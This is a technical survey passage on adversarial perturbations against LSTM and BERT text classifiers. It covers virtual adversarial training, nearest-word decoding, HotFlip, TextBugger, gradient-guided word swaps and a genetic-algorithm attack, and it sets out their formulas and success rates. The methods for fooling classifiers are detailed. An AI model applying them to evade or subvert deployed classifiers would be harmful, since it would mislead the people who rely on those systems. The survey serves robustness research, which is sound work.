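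Moving "works" further in the direction of $w$ would do this, since it raises the score without changing the gradient. Making all four vectors ten times as long and $w$ a tenth of its size would also do it, but normalisation rules this out. The score would stay at 0.4405, and a step of length 0.3 would lower it only to 0.388.

### A version that needs no labels

The adversarial loss requires the correct label, but the IMDB dataset also contains 50,000 unlabelled reviews. *Virtual adversarial training*, which Miyato had earlier developed with other colleagues for images, compares the model's output on a perturbed review with its own output on the original. The comparison uses the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. For two classes, with a probability of "positive" of $p$ before the perturbation and $q$ after it,

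$$\mathrm{KL} = p \log\frac{p}{q} + (1-p)\log\frac{1-p}{1-q}.$$

The divergence is zero if the output doesn't change, and about 0.226 if the probability falls from 0.9 to 0.6. The virtual adversarial loss averages this quantity over labelled and unlabelled reviews. Minimising it makes the output change less when a review's embeddings are perturbed slightly, whether or not the classification is correct.

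Finding the worst perturbation takes an extra step. At the original review, $q = p$ and the divergence is at its minimum, so its gradient is zero and gives no direction. Miyato and colleagues therefore add a small random vector $d$ first and take the gradient there:

$$r_{\text{v-adv}} = \epsilon\,\frac{g}{\|g\|_2}, \qquad g = \nabla_{s+d}\,\mathrm{KL}\big[p(\cdot \mid s; \hat\theta)\,\|\,p(\cdot \mid s+d; \hat\theta)\big].$$

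They describe this as one round of the power method, which finds the direction in which a matrix stretches vectors most. Here, the matrix contains the second derivatives of the divergence.

With two classes, the calculation becomes simpler. Let $\ell = \log\frac{q}{1-q}$ be the log-odds of "positive" at $s + d$. The derivative of the divergence with respect to $\ell$ is $q - p$, so

$$g = (q - p)\,\nabla \ell(s+d).$$

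The full step moves the probability further in whichever direction the random nudge moved it. The ordinary adversarial perturbation also follows the gradient of the log-odds, but evaluated at $s$ instead of $s+d$. So on a two-class problem such as IMDB, both methods perturb a given review along nearly the same line.

This suggests that the main advantage of the virtual method is that it can use unlabelled reviews. Sachan and colleagues' results fit this explanation. They trained a bidirectional LSTM, which also reads the text backwards. With only labelled reviews, adversarial training reduced its error on IMDB from 6.43% to 5.96%, and the virtual version reduced it to 5.98%. Adding unlabelled reviews lowered the virtual version's error to 5.52%. However, the unlabelled set included the text of the test reviews, so part of that gain may not carry over to reviews the model has never seen.

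### Test errors

On ordinary, unperturbed test texts, Miyato and colleagues measured these error rates, in per cent:

| Dataset | Baseline | Adversarial | Virtual adversarial | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB film reviews | 7.39 | 6.21 | 5.91 | 6.09 |
| Elec (Amazon electronics reviews) | 6.24 | 5.61 | 5.54 | 5.40 |
| RCV1 (Reuters news topics) | 7.40 | 7.12 | 7.05 | 6.97 |
| Rotten Tomatoes (film review snippets) | 17.9 | 16.8 | 19.1 | 16.6 |
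| DBpedia (Wikipedia categories) | 0.90 | 0.79 | 0.76 | not reported |

The baseline had the same pretraining and used dropout, which randomly zeroes parts of the embeddings during training. On the 25,000 IMDB test reviews, adversarial training led to 295 fewer errors than the baseline, and virtual adversarial training led to 370 fewer. The virtual version roughly matched the previous best error rate of 5.94%, which Rie Johnson and Tong Zhang had achieved with a more complicated bidirectional network.

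A control experiment replaced the adversarial perturbations with scaled Gaussian noise. Adding noise to labelled reviews only gave an error of 7.20%, or about 48 fewer misclassified reviews than the baseline. Miyato and colleagues give one figure per method on IMDB, with no spread over repeated runs, so a gain that small could be due to chance. Adding noise to both labelled and unlabelled reviews reduced the error to 6.78%. That is about 40% of the improvement from virtual adversarial training, so a good part of the benefit comes from training the model to give steady outputs on more text, even when the perturbations are in random directions, and the rest comes from using the gradient directions.

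On Rotten Tomatoes, unlike the other datasets, virtual adversarial training made the classifier worse. This dataset has only 9,596 labelled training snippets, averaging 20 words, and the unlabelled data came from 7.9 million Amazon reviews. Miyato and colleagues suggest that the loss on unlabelled text outweighed the loss on labels, so training favoured stable predictions over correct ones. Adding the adversarial loss, which uses labels, reduced the error to 16.6%.

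Their learning curves indicate that the gains come from less overfitting. The baseline's loss on IMDB test reviews began to rise again late in training, while the virtual method kept it low. The model trained adversarially on labelled reviews alone eventually overfitted too, and its loss rose on both ordinary and perturbed test reviews. Similarly, Sachan and colleagues found that their plain model began to overfit after five passes through the data and the adversarially trained one after ten, while the virtual version overfitted little.

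They reached an error of 4.32% by combining both losses with a third that rewards confident predictions on unlabelled text, and 4.15% when they also used a three-layer network. Training with the combined losses took roughly 45 passes of 20 minutes each, or 15 hours, compared with 15 minutes for the plain model.

### "Good" and "bad" move apart

Training on perturbations also changed the embeddings. Among the neighbours of "good", "bad" fell from third place to nineteenth with adversarial training, twenty-first with virtual adversarial training, and sixth with random noise. Among the neighbours of "bad", "good" fell from fourth to thirty-sixth.

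The change in distance is smaller than the change in rank suggests. The cosine distance between the two words rose from 0.361 to 0.463, which widens the angle between them from about 50 to 57 degrees. If both vectors had length 16, the distance between them would grow from 13.6 to 15.4. The ranks changed more because near-synonyms moved closer at the same time. The distances from "great" to its fifteen nearest neighbours ranged from 0.244 to 0.399 before the change and from 0.159 to 0.331 after it.

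Miyato and colleagues explain that adversarial training separates words that share a grammatical role but differ in meaning, because it prevents a small change from inverting a sentence's meaning. The perturbations are far too small to turn the vector for "good" into the vector for "bad", so the effect must be indirect. The linear example suggests how it could work. The score has to differ between "works" and "fails", but the adversarial loss penalises a score that changes quickly with the embeddings. A model can meet both requirements by placing the two words further apart, so that the score changes gradually between them.

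Ordinary training on sentiment labels can also separate opposites. In the word2vec vectors that Sachan and colleagues started with, "bad" was among the ten nearest neighbours of "good", but this training removed it from the list before they added any perturbations. Their combined method then added more words of praise, including "well-acted" and "thought-provoking".

### An attack or a way to train

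The 2019 review by Xu and colleagues lists the method of Miyato, Dai and Goodfellow among attacks on text classification and says its purpose is to fool an LSTM classifier, though it adds that the attack changes the word embeddings and not the sentence. Miyato and colleagues, however, offer the method "exclusively as a means of regularizing a text classifier", that is, of reducing overfitting, since an adversary presumably can't reach the embedding layer.

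The formula for $r$ describes an attack, since $r$ points in the direction that raises the loss fastest, but the experiments test whether training on these perturbations improves accuracy on ordinary text. They don't model an attacker with a realistic way to submit the vectors, and the paper doesn't count how many classifications the perturbations flip.

Barham and Feizi (2019), in *Interpretable Adversarial Training for Text*, also consider the method an excellent regulariser. They object that the perturbed vectors don't naturally correspond to words, which makes it hard to understand why the classifier fails on them or to check that the original label still applies. They add that perturbing every word in a review may increase the chance of reversing its true label. The small movements calculated above make a reversal seem unlikely if each vector keeps the meaning of its nearest word, but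 a reader can't confirm that assumption by looking at the vectors.

Miyato and colleagues come closest to measuring an attack in their learning curve for the loss on perturbed test reviews, with $\epsilon = 5$. But average loss doesn't determine accuracy. A classifier that gave every correct label a probability just above 0.5 would have an average loss of about 0.69 and an accuracy of 100%. A classifier that gave one correct label in ten a probability of 0.001 and the others a probability near 1 would have about the same average loss, but an accuracy of 90%.

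Xu and colleagues define robustness differently, as the length of the smallest perturbation that changes the classification. That length is 0.251 for "The plot works", and averaging it over many reviews would show how easily an LSTM's classifications change. A short literature search found no measurement of how far an LSTM text classifier's accuracy falls under embedding perturbations of a stated maximum length, though one may well exist.

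Deka, Stipanović and Tomlin (2020), in *Dynamically Computing Adversarial Perturbations for Recurrent Neural Networks*, compute the perturbation for each input as it arrives, from the current input and the network's hidden states, without using later inputs. In the three-word example, an attacker who perturbed each word by the same amount in this way would bring the score to −0.084, almost as low as the best perturbation does.

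They tested a plain recurrent network that read images of handwritten digits one row of pixels at a time. Its accuracy fell from 96% to 61.34% with a perturbation size of 0.05, and to 29.76% with 0.1. They also attacked a gated recurrent unit, a simpler relative of the LSTM, that recognised activities such as walking and sitting from motion sensors. The attack changed at least 84% of the correct classifications it was tried on for five of the six activities, and 21% for the sixth, lying down.

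LSTM gates evidently don't guarantee protection against small changes to continuous inputs. But unlike perturbed word vectors, these perturbed sensor readings could occur in practice, because sensor readings can take any value. Deka and colleagues also trained an LSTM on IMDB reviews, but there they converted the perturbations back into words and showed two examples without reporting a success rate.

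For text, the closest measurement comes from a 2019 paper by Gao and Oates. *Universal Adversarial Perturbation for Text Classification* attacked BERT, a transformer, by looking for a single vector that causes errors when added to the embedding of every token (a word or piece of a word) in any text. On SST-2, a dataset of short passages from film reviews, BERT classified 92.9% correctly. Adding a vector found this way reduced accuracy to 82.3% when its length was 0.1 and to 58.5% when its length was 0.2, not far above the 50% expected from random guessing. With a random vector of length 0.2, accuracy was 93.1%.

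Gao and Oates also measured how much the perturbation changed each token's nearest neighbours. With the adversarial vector of length 0.2, tokens kept on average 83.5% of their five nearest neighbours. When each token received its own random vector of that length, they kept only 71.9%, but accuracy was still 92.4%. The adversarial vector changed the neighbours less but reduced accuracy far more, so a token's nearest neighbours are a poor guide to how the classifier will treat its perturbed vector.

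BERT's figures don't apply directly to an LSTM, which has different embeddings and combines them differently. They probably also understate BERT's weakness, because Gao and Oates used one vector for all texts, while Miyato and colleagues computed a new perturbation for each review. Gao and Oates also seem not to have found the most damaging vector. With a limit of 0.15, their main experiment reduced accuracy to 70.4%, but runs with a different optimiser and only part of the training data reduced it to between 58.8% and 66.3%.

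## Turning perturbed vectors back into words (2018 to 2020)

To produce a review that someone could actually post, an attacker has to convert the perturbed vectors back into words. The obvious way is *nearest-word decoding*, which replaces each vector with the word whose embedding lies closest to it:

$$\mathrm{dec}(v_t + r_t) = \text{word } k \text{ that minimises } \|v_t + r_t - v_k\| .$$

Decoding each vector to its nearest word divides embedding space into cells, one around each word. A small perturbation leaves the vector in its original cell, so decoding returns the original word. A large one moves the vector into another cell, but the word there may be unrelated to the original.

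### Too small or too large

Both problems appear in the three-word example. A budget of 0.251 is enough to flip the label of "The plot works" in embedding space. If the attacker keeps moving the vectors in the same direction and decodes them, the results are:

| Budget | Decoded text | Score of the decoded text |
|---|---|---|
| up to 0.62 | the plot works | 0.4405 |
| 0.63 | fails plot works | 0.076 |
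| 0.64 to 12 | fails plot plot | −0.324 |
| above 15.3 | fails fails fails | −1.084 |

Between 0.251 and 0.62, the classifier labels the perturbed vectors "negative", but they decode to the original sentence, which the classifier labels "positive". The first decoded text that it labels "negative" is "fails plot plot", which isn't a sentence.

In the last row, the original words no longer matter. Expanding the squared distance to a word $k$ gives

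$$\|v_t + r_t - v_k\|^2 = \|v_t + r_t\|^2 - 2(v_t + r_t)^\top v_k + \|v_k\|^2 .$$

The first term is the same for every word. When $r_t$ is very long, $r_t^\top v_k$ dominates the other terms, so the decoded word is the one whose vector extends furthest in the direction of the perturbation, regardless of the original word.

The distance a vector must move before it decodes to something else depends on the direction. If another word is at distance $d$, and $\theta$ is the angle between the perturbation and the line to that word, the vector becomes closer to the other word once

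$$\|r_t\| \cos\theta > d/2 .$$

In 256 dimensions, a random direction is nearly perpendicular to almost every line from one word's vector to another's. In one IMDB vocabulary of 87,008 words, even the best-aligned word would have a cosine of only about 0.27. Two unrelated vectors of typical length 16 are about 22.6 apart, so the perturbation would need a length of about 42, more than twice that of the word vector. Gradients aren't random directions, but this helps explain why a perturbation that isn't aimed at any word has to be so large to change the decoded word.

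Barham and Feizi observed the first problem in trained LSTMs. They examined perturbations from three training methods, including that of Miyato and colleagues, and noted that with the best training settings, the perturbed vectors tended to remain closer to the original word than to any other. The second problem had already appeared in an attack on a classifier that reads characters, described in *Deep Text Classification Can be Fooled* (2017). Applying the fast gradient sign method to a short description of a motorcycle changed the classifier's answer from "Means of Transportation" to "Company", but the new text was unreadable.

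### Gradient attacks followed by decoding

Zhitao Gong and colleagues proposed combining gradient attacks with nearest-word decoding in 2018. Xu, Zhong and colleagues describe three versions in *Elephant in the Room* (2020). One moves the embeddings along the sign of the gradient, and another along the gradient itself. The third uses DeepFool, an attack on images that repeatedly approximates the classifier with a linear one and takes the shortest step to the boundary between two classes. For the linear classifier in the example, that step is 0.251 long, too short to change any decoded word. DeepFool therefore has to go well past the boundary to be useful on text.

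Gong and colleagues reported very high-quality adversarial texts that differed from the originals by only a few words. They measured quality by Word Mover's Distance, the smallest total distance the word vectors of one text must move to match those of another. By this measure, replacing "good" with "bad" is a small change if the two words' vectors are close, even though it reverses the meaning.

Other researchers got worse results from the method. In *TEXTBUGGER*, Li, Ji and colleagues (2018) used two versions of it as baselines for their own attack, which misspells or replaces important words. Their LSTM classified 90.7% of IMDB test reviews correctly before any attack.

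| Attack on the IMDB LSTM | Success rate | Words changed |
|---|---|---|
| Random changes | 0.8% | 10% |
| Gradient sign, then nearest word | 31.5% | 9.0% |
| DeepFool, then nearest word | 26.3% | 3.6% |
| TextBugger | 86.7% | 6.9% |

The decoding attacks clearly beat random changes, so some of the gradient's information survives the conversion into words. But they failed on more than two thirds of the reviews. On short film-review snippets, they succeeded about a quarter of the time, compared with 80.2% for TextBugger. According to *Discrete Adversarial Attacks and Submodular Optimization* (2018), attacks that use embedding gradients are efficient but have a poor success rate.

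One reason may be that the sign method is poor at selecting which words to replace. It moves every word vector the same distance, so a word changes if it has a close neighbour in roughly the right direction, regardless of how much the word affects the classifier's output. An important word with no close neighbours stays the same. TextBugger instead ranks words by importance and changes them in that order.

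Decoding can also reverse a review's meaning, because opposites often have similar vectors. Li and colleagues found that in embeddings such as word2vec, "better" can be the nearest neighbour of "worst".

Xu, Zhong and colleagues examined the decoded texts more closely, comparing their quality across equally strong attacks. They attacked classifiers of restaurant reviews of up to 50 words and adjusted each attack until accuracy fell to roughly 90%, 80% or 70%. One of their measures was BLEU, which scores the overlap in words and short phrases between two texts from 0 to 100. The table below gives the weakest and strongest settings against a bidirectional LSTM with attention, a layer that gives more weight to important words. This classifier was 96.8% accurate without an attack.

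| Attack | Weak: accuracy | Weak: BLEU | Strong: accuracy | Strong: BLEU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient sign | 93.0% | 34.6 | 72.7% | 2.7 |
| Gradient | 93.4% | 29.1 | 77.8% | 4.6 |
| DeepFool | 94.7% | 20.1 | 72.1% | 3.1 |
| One word at a time | 91.7% | 64.7 | 75.3% | 41.2 |
| HotFlip | 92.5% | 92.6 | 75.3% | 80.0 |

The first three attacks decode all the perturbed vectors at once. The fourth, by Tsai and colleagues, also finds replacements by nearest-word decoding, but it inserts them one at a time, starting with the most vulnerable words. HotFlip uses gradients to choose individual replacements without decoding a perturbed vector. Human readers judged its texts to be poor paraphrases despite their high BLEU scores, so a high score doesn't guarantee that the meaning survives.

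A BLEU score of 2.7 means that little of the original text is left. BLEU averages the overlap of single words, pairs, triples and quadruples. If a share $q$ of the words survives at random positions, the score is roughly $100\,q^{2.5}$, so a score of 2.7 means about a quarter of the words survive. Xu, Zhong and colleagues call the typical output of the two gradient versions "word salad" and conclude that mapping perturbed embeddings directly to words doesn't work. The attack that changes one word at a time scores much higher, which suggests that much of the damage comes from changing words that didn't need to change.

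These results are hard to reconcile with those of Li and colleagues, whose sign attack changed only 9% of the words. By the same rough formula, that would give a BLEU score of about 79. The IMDB reviews are longer and the classifiers differ, but it isn't clear that these differences explain such a large gap. In both experiments, though, attacks that choose words individually did better.

Automatic fluency checks can miss word salad. Xu, Zhong and colleagues first tried a BERT model trained to classify sentences as acceptable or unacceptable English, but it rated word salad from the gradient attack as very acceptable. They then switched to another language model. On average, it rated the texts from DeepFool's strongest attack on the plain bidirectional LSTM as slightly more fluent than the originals, although the attacked texts had a BLEU score of 2.9.

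A trained decoder can replace the nearest-word rule. In *On Adversarial Examples for Text Classification by Perturbing Latent Representations* (2024), an encoder turns a text into a vector, the attack takes one sign step, and a decoder trained to reconstruct texts converts the result back into words. Unlike nearest-word decoding, which treats each position separately, the decoder can take the whole text into account, but it may also introduce its own changes. In 2019, Barham and Feizi rejected this general approach for IMDB because such decoders often reconstruct long texts poorly.

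### Directions towards real words

Sato, Suzuki and colleagues (2018), in *Interpretable Adversarial Perturbation in Input Embedding Space for Text*, restricted the perturbation before computing it, so that every movement could be described in terms of real words. For the word at position $t$, they take the ten words with the nearest embeddings and compute a direction of length 1 towards each:

$$d_{t,k} = \frac{v_k - v_t}{\|v_k - v_t\|} .$$

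The perturbation is a weighted sum of these directions:

$$r_t = \sum_{k=1}^{10} \alpha_{t,k}\, d_{t,k} .$$

The attack now has to choose the weights $\alpha_{t,k}$. Starting from weights of zero, the chain rule gives the effect of each weight on the loss $J$:

$$\frac{\partial J}{\partial \alpha_{t,k}} = d_{t,k}^\top g_t ,$$

where $g_t$ is the gradient of the loss with respect to the word's embedding. Each neighbour's score is therefore the dot product of its direction with the loss gradient. A high score means that moving towards this neighbour raises the loss quickly. The method then scales the scores for the whole review so that the full list of weights has length $\epsilon$:

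$$\alpha_{t,k} = \epsilon\, \frac{d_{t,k}^\top g_t}{\sqrt{\sum_{s,j} (d_{s,j}^\top g_s)^2}} .$$

For "works" in the three-word example, the direction that raises the loss is $-w = (-1, -0.5)$. Up to a common factor, the scores are 0.74 for "plot", 0.30 for "fails" and 0.15 for "the". "Plot" scores highest, even though replacing "works" with it would lower the classifier's output by only 0.4, compared with 0.8 for "fails". This is because the scores measure the effect per unit of distance, and "fails" is five times as far from "works" as "plot" is. Multiplying each score by the distance to the word estimates the effect of a full replacement.

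Restricting the directions makes each step less effective. Ten directions span at most 10 of the 256 dimensions. If the gradient pointed in a random direction, the best perturbation of a given length within those 10 dimensions would raise the loss about $\sqrt{10/256} \approx 0.2$ times as much as an unrestricted one. Real gradients may align better with the directions toward nearby words, since the classifier learned from texts that contain those words.

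Sato and colleagues used a budget of 15 to limit the weights, whereas the unrestricted method used a budget of 5 to limit how far the vectors move, so the two numbers aren't directly comparable. If several neighbours lie in similar directions, their contributions add up and the vector moves further than expected from the length of the weights.

The restriction barely changed how much the method helped in training. In Sato and colleagues' own runs on IMDB, the LSTM's error was 6.08% with restricted perturbations, 6.12% with unrestricted ones and 7.05% with none. The first two differ by ten reviews out of 25,000. With unlabelled reviews added, the errors were 5.66% for the restricted method and 5.69% for the unrestricted one. The restricted method did better on electronics reviews (5.58% against 5.94%) and slightly worse on DBpedia's Wikipedia categories (0.99% against 0.92%).

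They had expected the restriction to reduce accuracy, and they suggest that the directions towards real words carry useful information. In the control experiments, moving towards randomly chosen neighbours gave an error of 6.69% on IMDB, little better than the 6.74% from random noise, which indicates that the gradient matters too.

### "Better" to "worse", "this" to "that"

With the restricted method, a person can see what the perturbation does to each word by finding the neighbour with the largest weight. In one positive sentence, the method moved "better" towards "worse". For comparison, Sato and colleagues found the word whose direction best matched each perturbation from the older, unrestricted method. The best match for the end-of-text marker's perturbation was "Analyze", and in another task the best match for that of "practise" was the misspelling "UNFORTUNETELY". They explain that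 these perturbations barely pointed towards any word, so even the best matches were poor.

A readable direction can still change a word's meaning, because the method picks the word's ten neighbours by distance alone and these can include opposites, such as "worse" for "better".

To produce text, Sato and colleagues found the largest weight in a review and replaced the word with the corresponding neighbour. In one example, a negative review begins by complaining about "this sorry movie". Replacing "this" with "that" changed the classifier's prediction from "negative" to "positive". Any reader would still call the review negative, since it goes on to say that the film should never have been made. In another example, replacing "of this film" with "from THIS film" changed the prediction for a positive review to "negative".

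These are errors on real text, and the changes are much less noticeable than Papernot and colleagues' replacement of "I" with "Excellent". But Sato and colleagues present them as typical examples and give no success rate, so it isn't clear how often such a replacement works. They also print the labels but not the probabilities. The "sorry movie" review includes a sentence praising a different film, *An American Werewolf in London*, so the classifier may have been close to undecided before the change.

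The replacement word also gives the classifier a different input from the perturbed vector. If the directions were perpendicular, a budget of 15 spread evenly over 239 words would move each vector by about 1, while the nearest neighbour of "great" is about 11 away. The gradient may not accurately predict the effect of a change that large, so the attacker still has to run the classifier on the new text.

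### One neighbour, and only some of the words

Barham and Feizi saw two remaining problems. First, nothing requires the weights to be positive, so a word can move away from a neighbour as well as towards it, and "away from 'worse'" doesn't correspond to any replacement. Second, the method perturbs every word in the review. Their alternative, *sparse projected gradient descent*, starts from the unrestricted gradient step and adds two restrictions:

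1. Compute an unrestricted perturbation $r_t$ for each word.
2. Find the neighbour whose direction $d_{t,k}$ has the largest dot product with $r_t$, out of the 15 nearest, and keep only the part of $r_t$ along that direction, $(r_t^\top d_{t,k})\, d_{t,k}$.
3. Keep the perturbations of the words with the largest $\|r_t\|$ and set the rest to zero.

The paper's prose and pseudocode differ on how many words to keep in step 3. With sparsity set to 0.75, the pseudocode keeps the top quarter of the words, while the procedure described in the prose keeps the top three quarters. The results table lists "75% sparsity", which fits the pseudocode.

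Step 2 discards most of the perturbation. If the gradient were random relative to the 15 directions, the best of them would have a cosine of about 0.11 with it, and the perturbation would keep only 11% of its length. This may be why the method worked best with a nominal budget of 25, five times that of the unrestricted method. Even with that budget, the vectors may move less than they do under the unrestricted method. Step 3 discards less than it seems to, because it zeroes the perturbations of the words that affect the loss least. If all words mattered equally, keeping a quarter of them would retain half the length of the whole perturbation, and it would retain more if a few words dominate.

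In exchange, each perturbed word moves towards exactly one neighbour, and most words don't move at all. Barham and Feizi used *perplexity* to measure how natural the perturbed reviews were. Perplexity is lower when a language model assigns higher probabilities to the words.

| Training method | Perplexity of perturbed reviews | IMDB test error |
|---|---|---|
| No perturbation | 117.93 | 7.31% |
| Unrestricted | 122.53 | 6.42% |
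| Ten-neighbour method, here with 15 | 123.86 | 6.42% |
| Sparse projected | 119.02 | 6.46% |

The sparse method raised perplexity by 1.09, compared with 4.60 for the unrestricted method and 5.93 for Sato and colleagues' method. But the sparse method moves fewer words, and perhaps moves them less, so it would probably raise perplexity less even if its directions were no more meaningful. A fairer comparison would use perturbations that raise the classifier's loss by the same amount.

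Barham and Feizi argue that more realistic adversarial examples are better for training, because higher sparsity gave better accuracy in their experiments. Their final results don't strongly support this, since the most natural perturbations led to the highest error of the three methods. However, the difference is only ten reviews, and they kept the best of at least five runs for each model.

Barham and Feizi also print reviews in which they replace each perturbed word with the neighbour its vector moved towards. These texts are mostly grammatical, and they judged that few had clearly changed sentiment. However, the perturbed vectors are still closest to the original words, so the printed texts exaggerate the change to the classifier's input. The paper gives no success rate for the vectors or for the printed texts.

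### Choosing words as the LSTM reads

The methods above need the whole review before they can compute a gradient. Deka and colleagues perturb each word as it arrives and never return to an earlier one. They tested this attack on an LSTM with 64 hidden units and 50-dimensional GloVe vectors, which classified 82.7% of IMDB test reviews correctly.

Let $v_t$ be the original embedding and $\tilde v_t$ the perturbed one. The attack considers only words $k$ that lie on the same side as the perturbation,

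$$(v_k - v_t)^\top (\tilde v_t - v_t) \ge 0 ,$$

and picks the one closest to the original embedding $v_t$. (The prose says closest to the perturbed vector, but the formula measures the distance from the original.) This avoids both problems with nearest-word decoding. The length of the perturbation has no effect on the choice, so it can't be too small to matter or so large that the original word is forgotten.

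The condition is weak because it accepts any word within 90 degrees of the perturbation's direction. A word at 89 degrees qualifies even though moving towards it makes almost no progress in the intended direction. Papernot and colleagues' sign-matching rule has the opposite bias, since it selects the word that best matches the direction, regardless of distance. The 90-degree condition also accepts the original word, whose dot product and distance are both zero, so the attacker has to exclude it to ensure a change.

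To make the text more readable, Deka and colleagues first use the language model GPT-2 and a program that labels parts of speech to find words that fit after the previous four. They apply the rule only to the 20 best candidates. This excludes nearly all of the vocabulary, including words that might have fooled the classifier more easily. The replacements should fit the preceding words better, but the filter doesn't use the words that follow, and even a word that fits the context perfectly can reverse the meaning.

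In the paper's first example, the attack replaced nine of the 66 words in a negative review, and the classifier went from 99.99% confident that the review was negative to 97.88% confident that it was positive. "This film is really bad" became "this film is really fantastic". The reviewer still calls the film "garbage" later and says they would never watch it again, so most readers would probably consider the new review negative, or at least confused. In the second example, the replacements in a positive review produced the phrase "the story is extremely flawed", which is a real criticism. Deka and colleagues acknowledge that some replacements don't make sense.

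They also point out that because each word has only 20 candidates, an attacker could try each one in the review and see how the classifier's output changes, instead of comparing the candidates with the perturbed vector.

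## Attacks that search over the text directly (2018 to 2019)

An attacker who tries candidate words directly in the review doesn't have to convert vectors back into words, because every input to the classifier is already a text that someone could post. The set of possible inputs is finite, and the budget limits how many words change instead of how far vectors move. The attacker also has to show that the true label hasn't changed, since even one edit can reverse a review's meaning.

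### Counting edits

In *Discrete Adversarial Attacks and Submodular Optimization with Applications to Text Classification*, Lei, Wu and colleagues (2018) state the problem formally. Each word has a short list of permitted replacements, its *synonym set*. The attacker may change at most $m$ words and looks for the combination of replacements that maximizes the wrong label's score.

The three-word example has a four-word vocabulary, so there are only 64 possible texts and an attacker could try them all. A real review has too many. If each of 100 words has eight permitted replacements and the attacker may change 20 of them, there are more than $10^{38}$ candidates. Lei and colleagues prove that finding the best candidate is NP-hard in general, so attackers settle for a good one.

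The usual shortcut is a greedy search, which repeatedly makes the single change that helps most. Lei and colleagues show that this achieves at least 63% of the best possible increase in the wrong label's score if the changes have diminishing returns, meaning that each one helps less when the attacker has already made others. They prove this property for a recurrent network with a one-dimensional hidden state, positive weights, and a concave, non-decreasing activation function. The guarantee doesn't cover LSTMs, because their state has many dimensions and their gates can make one change amplify another.

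### Estimating a swap from one gradient

Even a single greedy step takes a lot of computation if the attacker considers the whole vocabulary. With a vocabulary of 10,000 words, an average IMDB review has about 2.4 million possible one-word swaps. *HotFlip* (Ebrahimi, Rao and colleagues, 2017) estimates the effect of all of them from one run of the classifier and one gradient calculation.

They represent a swap as a change to a one-hot vector. Replacing word $a$ with word $b$ at position $t$ subtracts 1 from entry $a$ of $x_t$ and adds 1 to entry $b$. To first order, the loss therefore changes by

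$$J(\text{new}) - J(\text{old}) \approx \frac{\partial J}{\partial x_{t,b}} - \frac{\partial J}{\partial x_{t,a}} .$$

The embedding of the word at position $t$ is $V^\top x_t$, so the chain rule gives $\partial J / \partial x_{t,k} = v_k^\top g_t$, where $g_t$ is the gradient of the loss with respect to that embedding. Substituting this into the first formula gives

$$J(\text{new}) - J(\text{old}) \approx (v_b - v_a)^\top g_t ,$$

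or the new embedding minus the old one, multiplied by the gradient. Multiplying the embedding matrix $V$ by $g_t$ scores every word in the vocabulary for that position at once.

This estimate takes magnitudes into account, unlike Papernot and colleagues' sign-matching rule. HotFlip also recomputes the gradient after each change and uses a beam search, which keeps several partly altered texts instead of only the best one.

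The estimate is exact for the linear classifier in the three-word example, but for an LSTM it leaves out the curvature. With $d = v_b - v_a$ and $H$ the matrix of second derivatives with respect to that embedding,

$$J(\text{new}) - J(\text{old}) = d^\top g_t + \tfrac{1}{2}\, d^\top H d + \dots$$

The linear term grows in proportion to the distance, and the curvature term grows with its square. In the IMDB model of Miyato and colleagues, replacing "great" with even its nearest neighbour moves the vector about 35 times as far as their perturbation moves an average word, so the curvature term is about 35 times as large relative to the linear term. A gradient that predicts the effect of an embedding perturbation well may therefore be a poor guide to the effect of replacing a word.

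The estimate can rank two swaps in the wrong order, as an invented example shows. Suppose the attacker wants to lower the score $\tanh(a) + \tanh(b)$, where $a$ depends on one word and $b$ on another, and currently $a = 2$ and $b = 0$. One swap would change $a$ to −2, and the other would change $b$ to −3. The slope of $\tanh$ is only 0.071 at 2 but 1 at 0, so the estimated changes in the score are −0.28 and −3. The true changes are −1.93 and −0.995. The attacker would pick the second swap, although the first lowers the score almost twice as much. The $\tanh$ and $\sigma$ functions in an LSTM flatten out in the same way.

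Lei and colleagues attributed the weakness of gradient attacks to the long distances between synonyms. They compared three ways of choosing replacements from the same synonym sets, changing up to 20% of the words in a text. The success rates below are for a convolutional network, which classifies a text from short windows of words, so they are only indirect evidence about LSTMs.

| How the attack chooses | Fake news | Spam | Yelp reviews |
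|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient estimate alone | 12.8% | 3.4% | 9.1% |
| Greedy search on the model's actual outputs | 28.4% | 24.9% | 45.0% |
| Gradient picks positions, actual outputs pick words | 45.4% | 45.3% | 55.9% |

The gradient is evidently more useful for finding important positions than for choosing words. Distance may not be the only reason. The gradient-only method chooses all its replacements from the gradient at the original text, so it ignores how changes affect one another. The classifier also kept dropout on during the attack, and Lei and colleagues suggest that this noise hid the small gains from changing one word at a time.

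### Letters are easier than words

HotFlip mainly targeted a classifier that builds a vector for each word from its letters and passes these vectors to a two-layer LSTM, which assigns news stories to one of four topics. By changing up to 10% of the characters, the attack fooled the classifier on more than 90% of the stories tested, even when success required 90% confidence in the wrong topic. Changing "mood" to "mooP" changed the predicted topic of a story about Soweto's birthday from "World" to "Sci/Tech". People could usually still tell what the stories were about, and their median accuracy fell only from 87.49% to 85.71%.

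In this model, changing one character can move a word's vector a long way even when the change hardly bothers a reader. After "past" became "pas!t", its nearest neighbours were words such as "pasturing" and "pastor". This is the reverse of the problem with "good" and "bad", which have opposite meanings but similar vectors.

Ebrahimi and colleagues also adapted Miyato and colleagues' training method to character embeddings. Training on perturbed vectors gave only partial protection against real misspellings. It reduced HotFlip's success rate from 98.16% to 87.43%, whereas training on HotFlip's own altered texts reduced it to 69.32%.

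Ebrahimi and colleagues found it much harder to fool a classifier by swapping whole words when they tried to preserve the meaning. They required the original word and its replacement to have a cosine similarity above 0.8 and the same part of speech, and they left common function words alone. Against a convolutional classifier of film-review snippets, one or two swaps succeeded on only 41 snippets, or 2% of those it had classified correctly. For example, the model's answer changed when "terrific" replaced "good" in "'enigma' is a good name for a movie this deliberately obtuse and unapproachable". The swap doesn't change a reader's verdict, because the praise is only for the title. *OutFlip* (2021), which uses the same attack method to generate requests that a dialogue system should recognise as unfamiliar, keeps the similarity and part-of-speech conditions.

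### A genetic algorithm

Alzantot, Sharma and colleagues (2018), in *Generating Natural Language Adversarial Examples*, do without gradients. Their attacker sees only the probabilities that the classifier outputs, and replaces words one at a time with a routine called Perturb. It works as follows:

1. Pick a word at random, favouring words with many close neighbours and skipping articles and prepositions.
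2. Find its eight nearest neighbours in GloVe vectors that Mrkšić and colleagues' method has adjusted to pull synonyms together and push opposites apart. Discard any that are more than 0.5 away.
3. Keep the four that a language model finds most likely in that place.
4. Try each one in the classifier and keep the one that gives the wrong label the highest probability.

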